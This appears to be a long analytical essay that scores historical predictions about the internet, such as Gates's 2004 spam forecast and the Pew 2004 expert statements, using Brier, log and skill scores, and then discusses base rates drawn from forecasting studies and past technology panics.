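At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that "two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, he was counting on a way to verify senders' identities and a system of small charges for sending e-mail. A filtering company quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* estimated that spam made up about 60% of all e-mail at the time.

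Two years later, security firms said Bill Gates had been wrong. Several years after that, Microsoft reported that spam was 97% of all e-mail, according to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Measured by the share of sent messages that were spam, the prediction scores 0.

The spam problem improved more in people's inboxes than in overall email traffic. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* noted at the time that people with modern filters saw far less spam, and that whether Microsoft had kept its promise depended on what "solving" spam means. A lenient scorer could therefore give 0.5. Filters were close to what the only spam prediction in Book and Frontani's collection described, although most run on the mail provider's servers rather than the user's own machine.

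A Microsoft spokesman softened Gates's prediction almost immediately, telling reporters that spam would fall to "a very manageable level." A scorer should use what Gates said, just as a scorer should use Sunstein's own warning instead of the firmer version reviewers gave it. The prediction scores 0.2 because spam still made up most of the world's email traffic and so was not solved, even if many users noticed it less.

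### Was there a "devastating" attack?

The 2004 statement was that "at least one devastating attack" on the networked information infrastructure or the country's power grid would occur within ten years. It had the most support of the fourteen statements, with 66% agreeing and 11% disagreeing.

Whether the prediction is right depends on what "devastating" means. One respondent told Fox and colleagues that the answer was yes if the word meant very costly, but no if it meant a failure that spread through society with "widespread suffering or loss of life." Another called the prediction "dumb" because something devastating is likely to happen to anything big.

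The respondents had a good yardstick from the year before. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for more than a day. It was an accident, but it showed what a serious failure of the grid looked like. A criterion set well below that level would be:

- **What:** a single deliberate attack, physical or digital.
- **Size:** at least a million people in the United States lose electricity or internet access for 24 hours, or at least ten people die as a result.
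- **When:** between 20 September 2004, when the survey opened, and the end of 2014.

No known attack meets the terms of the prediction. In April 2013 gunmen shot 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008 without shutting down the internet. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic for weeks, but this happened outside the United States, and most people in Estonia could still get online.

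Larger attacks came after the deadline. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. An attack on the company Dyn in October 2016 made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many Americans for several hours. The NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide in 2017. Scoring these attacks would require a new question with a later deadline, and the first two would not meet this criterion even then.

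**The ruling is that the statement was false, and it scores 0.**

A scorer could instead give the prediction a 1, for true. If "devastating" means very costly, as some respondents took it, Conficker alone is probably enough, since one estimate put the damage at $9 billion. Simson Garfinkel thought such attacks were already routine. The statement also doesn't specify which country's information network must be attacked, so a scorer could count the attacks on Estonia. A score of 1 may be closer to what many of the 66% had in mind, because respondents who agreed mentioned threats ranging from terrorism to increasingly sophisticated viruses.

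The strict ruling is better because the lenient one makes the prediction almost certain to come true. If devastating attacks were already happening every year, predicting at least one more within ten years required no foresight. A compromise of 0.5 would count the statement as half right, so the next section calculates the scores under both rulings.

### The verdicts

| Prediction | Camp | Outcome verdict | Causal verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
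|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheingold, 1993: online personas can help swindlers | Pessimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | He described a danger | An early text in which he says how common it will be |
| Bellovin and Cheswick, 1994: the network security problem will not go away | Pessimist | 1 | None made | It has not | Nothing plausible |
| Schmidt, 1995: viruses will be an extraordinarily serious problem | Pessimist | 0.9 | Part of the outcome | ILOVEYOU reached millions of computers in 2000 | Evidence that the damage was trivial |
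| Stoll, 1995: digital cash will not make inroads until it works without fraud | Sceptic | 0.2 | None made | Online payment spread although fraud continued | A narrower meaning, confined to the electronic money of the 1990s |
| FTC staff, 1996: high-tech scams will increase and be harder to track | Pessimist | 0.95 | Part of the outcome | Reported losses per user rose many times over between 2005 and 2025 | Nothing plausible |
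| FTC staff, 1996: online shopping will take off once payment is reliable | Optimist | 0.9 | No verdict | Online sales are about a sixth of American retail | Evidence that sales took off before payment was reliable |
| Gates, 2004: spam will be solved in two years | Optimist | 0.2 (0 strict, 0.5 lenient) | Nothing to explain | Spam still dominated e-mail, though filters hid much of it | A definition based only on what reaches the inbox |
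| 2004: at least one devastating attack within ten years | Pessimist | 0 (opposite ruling: 1) | None made | No attack cut off a million Americans for a day | Reading "devastating" as "very costly" |
| FTC staff, 2008: the internet will remain fertile ground for fraud | Pessimist | 1 | Part of the outcome | Reported losses kept growing | Nothing plausible |
| Cybersecurity Ventures, 2016 and 2020: cybercrime will cost trillions of dollars a year | Pessimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Nobody measures the total as the firm defines it | A narrower definition, which would give 0 |

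## Calculating the scores of optimists and pessimists

A verdict covers only whether a predicted event happened, but a score also depends on how sure the forecaster was. If a devastating attack didn't happen, an expert who gave it a 55% chance made a much smaller mistake than one who gave it 95%.

### The Brier score and its rivals

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the usual scoring rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form it is:

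Brier score = average of (p − o)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no prediction is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so anyone reusing a published score should check which version was used.

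Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by announcing probabilities they didn't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when the forecaster announces p. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

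The simplest alternative is the **hit rate**, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. It gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%, so it ignores how confident the forecaster was. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

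The **log score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gave 1% to an event that happened gets 4.6, against 0.36 for someone who gave it 70%, and someone who gave it 0% gets an infinite score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a solar flare contest in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite log score, although its Brier score was slightly better than that of Trinity College Dublin, whose log score was 0.587.

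The log score is awkward for old predictions about the internet because writers in the 1990s said "will" and "never." A scorer who reads those words as 100% and 0% would give an infinite penalty to almost everyone who was ever wrong.

A **skill score** compares a forecaster with a simple baseline: 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score). Zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative number means they did worse. The baseline might be always saying 50%, always giving the base rate, or always predicting no change. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten days, and saying 30% every day would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill score is 0.55. This comparison slightly favors the baseline, because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on exactly three days.

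### The 2004 experts

The simplest way to turn the percentages that Fox and colleagues published into a probability is to divide the share who agreed with a statement by the combined share who agreed or disagreed. For the statement predicting a devastating attack, this gives 66 ÷ (66 + 11) = 0.857.

Seven of the fourteen statements concern democracy, relationships or crime. The table scores them first as true or false, and then with the fractional verdicts from the three domain sections. The statement on networks and trust gets a fractional score of 0.4, the average of 0.8 for larger networks and 0 for trust. It counts as false in the true-or-false scoring because the experts were asked about both together.

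| Statement | Camp | Crude probability | Simple verdict | Brier score | Fractional verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devastating attack | Pessimist | 0.857 | False | 0.735 | 0 | 0.735 |
| Arrests from surveillance | Pessimist | 0.797 | True | 0.041 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Zealot groups grow | Pessimist | 0.686 | True | 0.099 | 0.75 | 0.004 |
| Larger networks and more trust | Optimist | 0.661 | False | 0.437 | 0.4 | 0.068 |
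| Civic involvement rises | Optimist | 0.592 | False | 0.350 | 0.1 | 0.242 |
| Most votes cast online | Optimist | 0.478 | False | 0.228 | 0 | 0.228 |
| **Mean of these six** | | | | **0.315** | | **0.215** |
| Always saying 50%, same six | | 0.5 | | 0.250 | | 0.149 |
| Filtering and polarization | Pessimist | 0.464 | Disputed | 0.215 if false, 0.288 if true | 0.63 | 0.029 |

With simple verdicts, the experts scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Fractional verdicts lower everyone's score, because a verdict of 0.75 is never far from a cautious forecast. A scorer who uses them therefore has to recalculate the score for always answering 50%, instead of comparing the experts' 0.215 with the familiar 0.25. The experts still do worse after this recalculation.

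If the attack counts as true, they win:

| Measure, six statements, simple verdicts | Attack false | Attack true | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (higher is better) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.315 | 0.196 | 0.250 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.863 | 0.564 | 0.693 |
| Skill against 50% (higher is better) | −0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The verdict on the filtering statement matters much less than the verdict on the attack. Adding the filtering statement makes the mean 0.301 if it is false and 0.311 if it is true. Changing a verdict from false to true changes that item's Brier score by 1 − 2p, where p is the forecast probability, so the change is larger in size the further the forecast was from 50%. The change is 0.07 for filtering and −0.71 for the attack.

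#### Why the probabilities are crude

The share of experts who agreed with a statement doesn't measure how sure each of them was. Converting that share into a probability also ignores the experts who challenged the statement. Counting them as disagreeing lowers the attack probability to 0.786 and the mean Brier score to 0.245, almost the same as the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

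The experts may also have tended to agree with statements in general. The organisers tried to balance good, bad and neutral outcomes, yet more people agreed than disagreed with twelve of the fourteen statements, including some very ambitious ones.

Even if the probabilities were exact, six questions would be too few to show that the experts lacked skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a quick test for two forecasters who answer the same questions. The test adds up the squared differences between their probabilities, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. The result is the largest standard deviation that luck could give to the gap between their scores, if the questions are unrelated. For the experts and the 50% rival it is 0.089. The actual gap is 0.065, which luck could easily produce.

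### The verdict that decides the result

The attack statement accounts for 39% of the experts' total Brier penalty. It is the only one of the six statements whose removal brings their mean score below 0.25. The mean is 0.231 without it, and between 0.29 and 0.37 when any one of the other five is removed instead.

The wording gave them some excuse. A columnist at Campus Technology (2005) thought the statement was too complex to tell what respondents had meant by their answers, and that memories of the 2003 blackout would make it easy to agree about the power grid. An expert who thought only the grid was in danger would have had to agree, and so would one who thought only the internet was.

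According to Next TV's *Pew: Many 'Net Experts Predict Major Cyber Attack*, the 2014 canvassing asked whether an attack by 2025 would do tens of billions of dollars in damage and cause widespread harm to a nation's security. About 61% said yes and 39% said no. NotPetya, at about $10 billion, fell short of the threshold, so the statement was probably false, and treating the 61% as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.37. Experts were apparently too worried about a single huge attack even when the question specified the amount of damage, which partly supports the strict ruling on the 2004 statement.

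### Comparing the camps

None of the three optimistic statements from 2004 came true in full. Of the four pessimistic ones, two came true, the one about an attack did not, and the one about filtering is disputed. The experts gave the pessimistic statements a higher average crude probability (0.70) than the optimistic ones (0.58). They were right to rate the pessimistic statements as more likely, but both averages were too high, since the average fractional verdict was 0.57 for the pessimistic statements and 0.17 for the optimistic ones.

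These numbers describe one group of experts who answered every question, and they don't show how an optimist or a pessimist would have done. To estimate that, we can invent three people and give them the same seven questions. The optimist gives every hopeful statement a probability of 80% and every gloomy one 20%. The pessimist does the reverse. The sceptic, who doubts that the internet will change much, gives every statement 20%.

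| Forecaster | Correct, simple verdicts | Brier score, simple verdicts | Fractional verdicts | Fractional verdicts, attack true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2 of 7 | 0.469 | 0.330 | 0.416 |
| Pessimist | 5 of 7 | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| Sceptic | 5 of 7 | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.244 |
| Always 50% | – | 0.250 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

Under the simple verdicts, the statements about the attack and filtering are both false, and the pessimist and the sceptic tie exactly. If either statement is judged true, the pessimist leads by 0.126 to 0.297. The verdict on filtering barely affected the experts' score because their forecasts were close to 50%, but it changes the ranking of people with firmer opinions. The optimist comes last however the disputed statements are judged.

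With fractional verdicts, the pessimist leads the sceptic by 0.049, which could easily be due to chance. By MacKay's test, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores could be as large as 0.17, because there are only seven questions and their forecasts differ by 60 percentage points on four of them.

#### The wider collection

The domain sections also contain verdicts on predictions by individuals and agencies. Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, so they can't have a Brier score, but the verdicts on their predictions can be averaged. The table counts each compound statement once and leaves out predictions that are not yet due. The last column shows the average if all the unscorable predictions had failed, and then if all of them had come true.

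| Camp | Scored | Average outcome verdict | Cannot be scored | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 10 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| Pessimists | 14 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Sceptics | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.35 to 0.60 |

The pessimists score higher than the optimists even in the case least favourable to them, 0.51 against 0.36. But these predictions were not chosen at random, and a random sample from the Elon database could give a different gap.

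Three predictions, two of them by Clifford Stoll, are far too few to judge sceptics as a group.

#### When little changes

Sceptics should do best when effects turn out small, but a yes-or-no question often can't distinguish them from pessimists. Volunteering fell between 2004 and 2014, but by less than the five points set earlier as the threshold for a substantial change. A sceptic who said civic involvement would not rise much would have been right, and a pessimist who expected it to collapse would have been wrong, but both would have disagreed with the statement and earned the same score.

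The 2019 question on democracy separates them because it has three answers. Suppose we treat the shares as probabilities, so that 49% is the chance that technology weakens democracy by 2030, 33% that it strengthens it, and 18% that little changes. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the experts will earn:

- 0.40 if democracy weakens
- 0.72 if it gets stronger
- 1.02 if little changes

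Someone who gave each answer a one-third chance would score 0.67 whatever happened. A sceptic who gave little change an 80% chance and each of the other two answers 10% would score 0.06 if right and 1.46 if wrong.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the tournament that provides the best evidence on how sceptics do in general. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, 38 of which have been resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individuals' forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

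Expecting little change was a bad strategy for forecasting AI capabilities. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. They gave 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively, to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Being sceptical about capabilities is different from being sceptical about social effects. In the same tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about risks by 2100.

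### Outcomes and causes

The pessimists lead on outcomes but not on causes. Five of their predictions have separate verdicts on the outcome and the cause: Morozov on dictators, the 2004 statement on zealots, Nie on isolation, Twenge on teenage depression, and the 2012 description of young people's minds as "baleful". When the same invented pessimist (80%) and sceptic (20%) are scored on both, the pessimist does better on outcomes and the sceptic does better on causes.

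| Forecaster | Squared gap on outcomes | Squared gap on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| Sceptic | 0.344 | 0.085 |
| Always 50% | 0.110 | Less than 0.001 |

The pessimist scores much better on outcomes. The sceptic scores very slightly better on causes, but the person who refuses to commit scores much better than both. Adding the question of whether social media contributed substantially to polarization, which has a verdict of 0.4, slightly increases the sceptic's lead (0.077 against 0.107).

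Four of the five causal verdicts are exactly 0.5 because the evidence is weak, so anyone who says 50% will match them almost automatically and deserves little credit for it. If better studies eventually showed that all five causal claims were true, the pessimist's score would be 0.04 and the sceptic's 0.64. If all five were false, the scores would be reversed. For now, we can't use the causal claims to judge which camp understood the internet better.

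Optimists hardly appear in this comparison because most of the changes they predicted did not happen. It would be a mistake to count the missing causal verdicts in their favour or to penalise them twice for each failed prediction.

### Signs of a bad score

**One item can decide the result.** Readers can check for this by rescoring with each item left out in turn, as with the attack above. The problem also arises when several questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2024 who assumes one party will win the American presidency and bases every other answer on that guess. Half the time that one guess will be right and the forecaster will look brilliant. The 2004 statements on trust and civic involvement may be linked in this way, since both depend on whether going online brings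 people closer together.

**Ambiguous items have disappeared.** Of the 35 predictions in the table of camps, 8 (23%) cannot be scored. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the raters could not decide on slightly more than 10%. A long list of old predictions that has no category for ambiguous items is probably missing some, and the missing ones may not be spread evenly between the camps. Five of the eight here belong to pessimists, mainly because several of them described a danger without saying it would happen. A critic of the pessimists could count those five as failures and an admirer could count them as successes. The range in the table shows how much either choice would change the score.

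**Optimists and pessimists faced questions of unequal difficulty.** Paleka and colleagues show that this can strongly distort Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose 50 questions are coin tosses and 50 are about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for every coin toss scores 0.125. Another who says 5% for every rare event but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* separates out the part of the score that depends only on the questions. It equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, so it is 0.25 if half of them happened and 0.09 if a tenth did.

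When many people answer the same questions, scorers can adjust for how hard each question is. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each forecaster with others who answered the same question, because users of a forecasting site could otherwise improve their averages by choosing easy questions. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

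Neither method works for a prediction that only one person made. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions, and Luu warns that a judgment of John Naisbitt's vague predictions can't be compared with the percentages for other futurists. The pessimists' average of 0.70 has this problem. Their successes include predictions that network security would remain a problem, that the internet would stay fertile ground for fraud, and that dictators would use it for surveillance. The domain sections described all three as easy or as extensions of an existing trend. Without them, the average falls to 0.62.

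## From scores to base rates

Forecasters can use scores of past predictions to estimate a base rate for new ones, but an estimate from a handful of cases can be far from the true rate. In the 2004 canvassing, two of the three pessimistic statements came true and none of the three optimistic ones did, leaving aside the disputed statement on filtering. The raw rates are 67% and 0%, but three failures don't prove that the next optimistic prediction about a technology has no chance of coming true.

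### Estimating a base rate from three cases

The usual method starts by treating every possible base rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It then weights each possible rate by how well it fits the verdicts. If the true rate is r, the chance of two hits and a miss is proportional to r²(1 − r), which is 0.144 for a rate of 0.6, 0.081 for 0.9 and 0.009 for 0.1. A rate of 0.6 therefore fits the verdicts 16 times as well as 0.1, but less than twice as well as 0.9. The weighted average of all the possible rates is:

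(hits + 1) ÷ (predictions + 2)

The same weights give a 95% interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| Statements from 2004 | Hits | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| Pessimistic, if the attack counts as true | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Pessimistic, if filtering counts as false | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
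| Optimistic | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.60 |

The first and last intervals overlap a good deal, but the pessimists probably have the higher rate. The same calculation gives about a 93% chance that they do. Three cases are too few to show whether the pessimists' rate is closer to 30% or 90%.

In the wider collection, the 14 pessimistic predictions have an average verdict of 0.70, or about ten hits, which gives a base rate of 0.69 and an interval of 0.45 to 0.88. The ten optimistic predictions had about two hits, which gives a base rate of 0.25 and an interval of 0.06 to 0.52. These intervals are too narrow because the formula wrongly assumes that the predictions are a random sample and that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others.

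### Why fourteen predictions can count as four

Four of the pessimists' successful predictions were about online crime: that network security would remain a problem, that viruses would be serious, that high-tech scams would increase, and that the internet would continue to be a good place for fraud. All four came true for much the same reason, which is that criminals went online along with everybody else. Merging them into one prediction reduces the pessimists' total from 14 predictions to 11 and their average from 0.70 to 0.63.

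Most of the other predictions are linked too. If the internet had stalled in the mid-1990s, with most Americans still offline, the predictions about scams, police surveillance and time with friends would probably have failed together. They also cover the same country and roughly the same two decades, so a financial crisis or a change in American politics could affect several verdicts at once.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the outcomes of any two predictions have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always succeed or fail together), then n predictions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

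n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 14 pessimistic predictions carry as much information as 3.9 independent predictions. Three hits out of four give a base rate of 0.67 with an interval of 0.28 to 0.95, which is not much more precise than the estimate from the three statements from 2004. Collecting more predictions about the internet would hardly help, because at that correlation even a thousand carry less information than five independent ones.

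The 0.2 is a guess, since data on one technology can't show how much success rates differ between technologies. A larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), gives some idea of the size of such correlations. It checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly reports by governments and international organisations. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 came true, but only 19 of 76 did in *Facing the Future*, a report for the OECD. The counts for all 16 documents imply a correlation of about 0.08 between forecasts in the same document. Even this small correlation makes the 435 forecasts only as informative as about 100 independent ones, and widens the interval around the overall success rate of 35% from 30–39% to 26–44%. Forecasts about a single technology are probably more strongly correlated than forecasts in a report that covers topics from population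 to energy.

### How other forecasters have done

The internet is only one case, so it helps to know how well people have predicted other things. No existing record is a close match. The studies of social change run for a year or less, and the studies of long-range forecasts are mostly about technology, population and the economy.

#### Political experts

The best-known record is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgment, which covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). For a typical question, the expert rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Because the three outcomes covered every possibility, Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing.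 He also compared them with simple statistical rules.

The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating the simple rules, and specialists did little better than experts from other fields. Tetlock rejects the common reading that the study proves experts are no better than chance. The difference matters for base rates, because failing to beat a simple rule is a much milder criticism when the rule is good. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and their results could not affect their reputations.

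Forecasters did better in a later tournament with public winners, begun by American intelligence agencies in 2011. The best method used by Tetlock's winning team put 86.2% of its daily forecasts on the right side of 50%. That rate doesn't carry over to predictions about the internet. Most of the tournament's questions came due within a year, and daily forecasts include the last days before a deadline, when the answer is often obvious. Any hit rate also depends partly on how the questions were chosen, and according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

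A small part of the original study collected forecasts for 25 years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, after the last of them came due in 2022. Specialists predicted which countries would become declared nuclear powers better than non-specialists did, with a Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Only 47 people took part, but the results suggest that expertise can improve long-range forecasts on one subject and not on another.

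#### Social scientists

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested predictions much closer to the subject of the internet debate. Teams of social scientists received several years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including political polarization, life satisfaction and racial bias, and forecast the following months. The first tournament began in May 2020 with 86 teams and ran for a year, and the second had 120 teams and ran for six months.

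The benchmarks were three simple rules: use the historical average, assume a random walk from the latest value, or extend a straight line. The scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and five in the second. For polarization in the second tournament, extending a straight line gave about half the error of the scientists' forecasts. In the first tournament, a sample of 802 ordinary Americans did about as well as the scientists on eight measures.

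The pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict, and forecasting the exact level of a measure is harder than forecasting whether it will go up or down. But the teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone. About half the teams used no data model, and neither did most people who made predictions about the internet in the 1990s.

In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023), Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues asked more than 700 scientists, mostly psychologists, to predict only the direction in which the pandemic would change American society. The scientists made their predictions in spring 2020. At six months they were right 50.5% of the time across ten subjects, about the same as tossing a coin. After a year they were right 35.1% of the time across five subjects. A sample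 of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well as the scientists at six months.

The one-year figure has a very narrow 95% interval, from 33.3% to 37.1%, because hundreds of people answered. But they all answered the same five questions, so their predictions were correlated. A majority was right on two of the questions. Depression alone accounts for much of the change between the two dates. Most of the scientists expected it to rise, so 89% were right after six months and 9% after a year. Another pandemic could easily produce a quite different average.

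#### Long-range forecasts of technology

The 435 forecasts that Mullins checked looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years and still succeed. Success rates were 41% for population, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The time horizon made almost no difference to the success rate.

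That last result conflicts with an earlier study by the same firm, which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded only 14% of the time. Both studies used the same rule for success, so the difference must come mainly from which forecasts the researchers collected. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the later study, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from old long-range forecasts, partly because hardly any came with a probability. He was also unconvinced by the study's estimate of how well random guessing would do.

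A third study, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), reached a much higher figure. Ten senior army scientists judged 81 forecasts for 2020 made by five writers in the 1990s, one of them a novelist, and gave them an average score of 0.76. They rated 81% of the forecasts at least half right and found that 89% pointed to a promising line of research.

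The rules explain much of this success. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, even if no army used it. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Similarly, internet forecasters were often right about what the technology would be able to do, but much less reliable about how society would respond.

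#### Famous futurists

Well-known futurists are at the other extreme. Luu took their names from Wikipedia's list, a sensible way to avoid picking favourites, and found that all of them had poor records. Their scores included 3% for Michio Kaku, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 10% for Patrick Dixon. For contrast, Luu then chose some good forecasters from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%). Caplan mostly made cautious predictions or bet against other people's rash ones.

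Only the first group can provide a base rate, because Luu chose the second for having done well. That rate also depends heavily on the judge. Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil a much higher rate than Luu did, although they scored a different list of predictions.

### What the history of panics can show

People most often compare a new warning about technology to past panics. The psychologist Amy Orben described the pattern of these panics in a 2020 article, "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics." She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

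Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, usually with young people, and adults start to worry.
2. Politicians ask scientists to find out whether it is harmful.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

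Orben persuasively explains why similar fears keep coming back and why research settles them so slowly, but this explanation doesn't give a hit rate for those fears. A fear can fade because it was groundless, because people got used to the harm, or because they found something newer to worry about. According to Orben, the research often stopped before anyone had settled the question.

The other difficulty is that people seldom use the word "panic" for a warning that proved right, so a list of panics has the same selection bias as a list of famous bad predictions. Anyone who used such a list to judge a new warning would greatly underestimate the chance that the warning is right.

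Some fears about older media look sound in hindsight, and fears for civic life look better supported than fears for children's minds. In the 1930s people worried that radio would give demagogues power over a mass audience. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that broadcasts by one radio station caused about a tenth of the participation in the Rwandan genocide. Matthew Gentzkow compared American cities that got television at different times, and found in 2006 that its arrival lowered voter turnout by enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the decline since the 1950s. In 2008 he and Jesse Shapiro used the same method to study children and found no sign that early viewing had lowered their later test scores.

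These examples can't supply a base rate either, because they are a handful of well-known studies rather than a random sample. They do refute the claim that such warnings are always wrong. A usable rate would require a random sample of warnings from 1930s or 1950s newspapers, along with the hopeful predictions from the same pages.

### Choosing a reference class, and reporting more than one

Suppose someone warns that a new communication technology will do serious social harm within ten years. A forecaster's starting estimate of the chance that the warning is right could be almost anything, depending on which past cases they think are similar.

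| Reference class | Record | Base rate | 95% interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous media panics | Almost no hits | Near 0 | None | People chose the cases by their outcome |
| Well-known futurists (Luu) | 3%, 7% and 10% | Below 0.10 | None | One judge, and mostly predictions about technology |
| Long-range forecasts of all kinds (Mullins) | 152 of 435 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 | Few are about social effects |
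| All the 2004 statements with a simple verdict | 2 of 6 | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.71 | Mixes hopes with fears |
| Psychologists on the pandemic (Hutcherson and colleagues) | Clearly right on 4 of 10 subjects | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.69 | Looks only six months ahead |
| Pessimistic 2004 statements | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.93 | Three cases |
| Pessimistic internet predictions, wider collection | About 10 of 14, worth about 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 | Not a random sample |
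| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 81 forecasts | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.85, ignoring correlation | Asks only whether a device exists |

The narrow classes resemble the new warning more closely than the broad ones do but have far fewer cases, so neither end of the table is automatically better.

Even a class with a clear definition can have an arbitrary boundary. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues listed 21 plausible candidates for nuclear weapons in 1997, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, had tested a bomb by 2022, a base rate of about 10%. Counting all of the world's roughly 200 countries, including places like Iceland and Fiji, would have given a rate of 1% over the same 25 years. The right rate depends on whether the country in question is more like Iran or Iceland.

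With this much choice, a forecaster who gives a single base rate may have chosen it to suit a conclusion, even unintentionally. It is better to write down three or four reference classes before looking up their rates, then report every rate with its number of cases, its interval and the rule for counting a hit. The forecaster should leave out any class whose members were picked by outcome, such as the famous panics, and say so.

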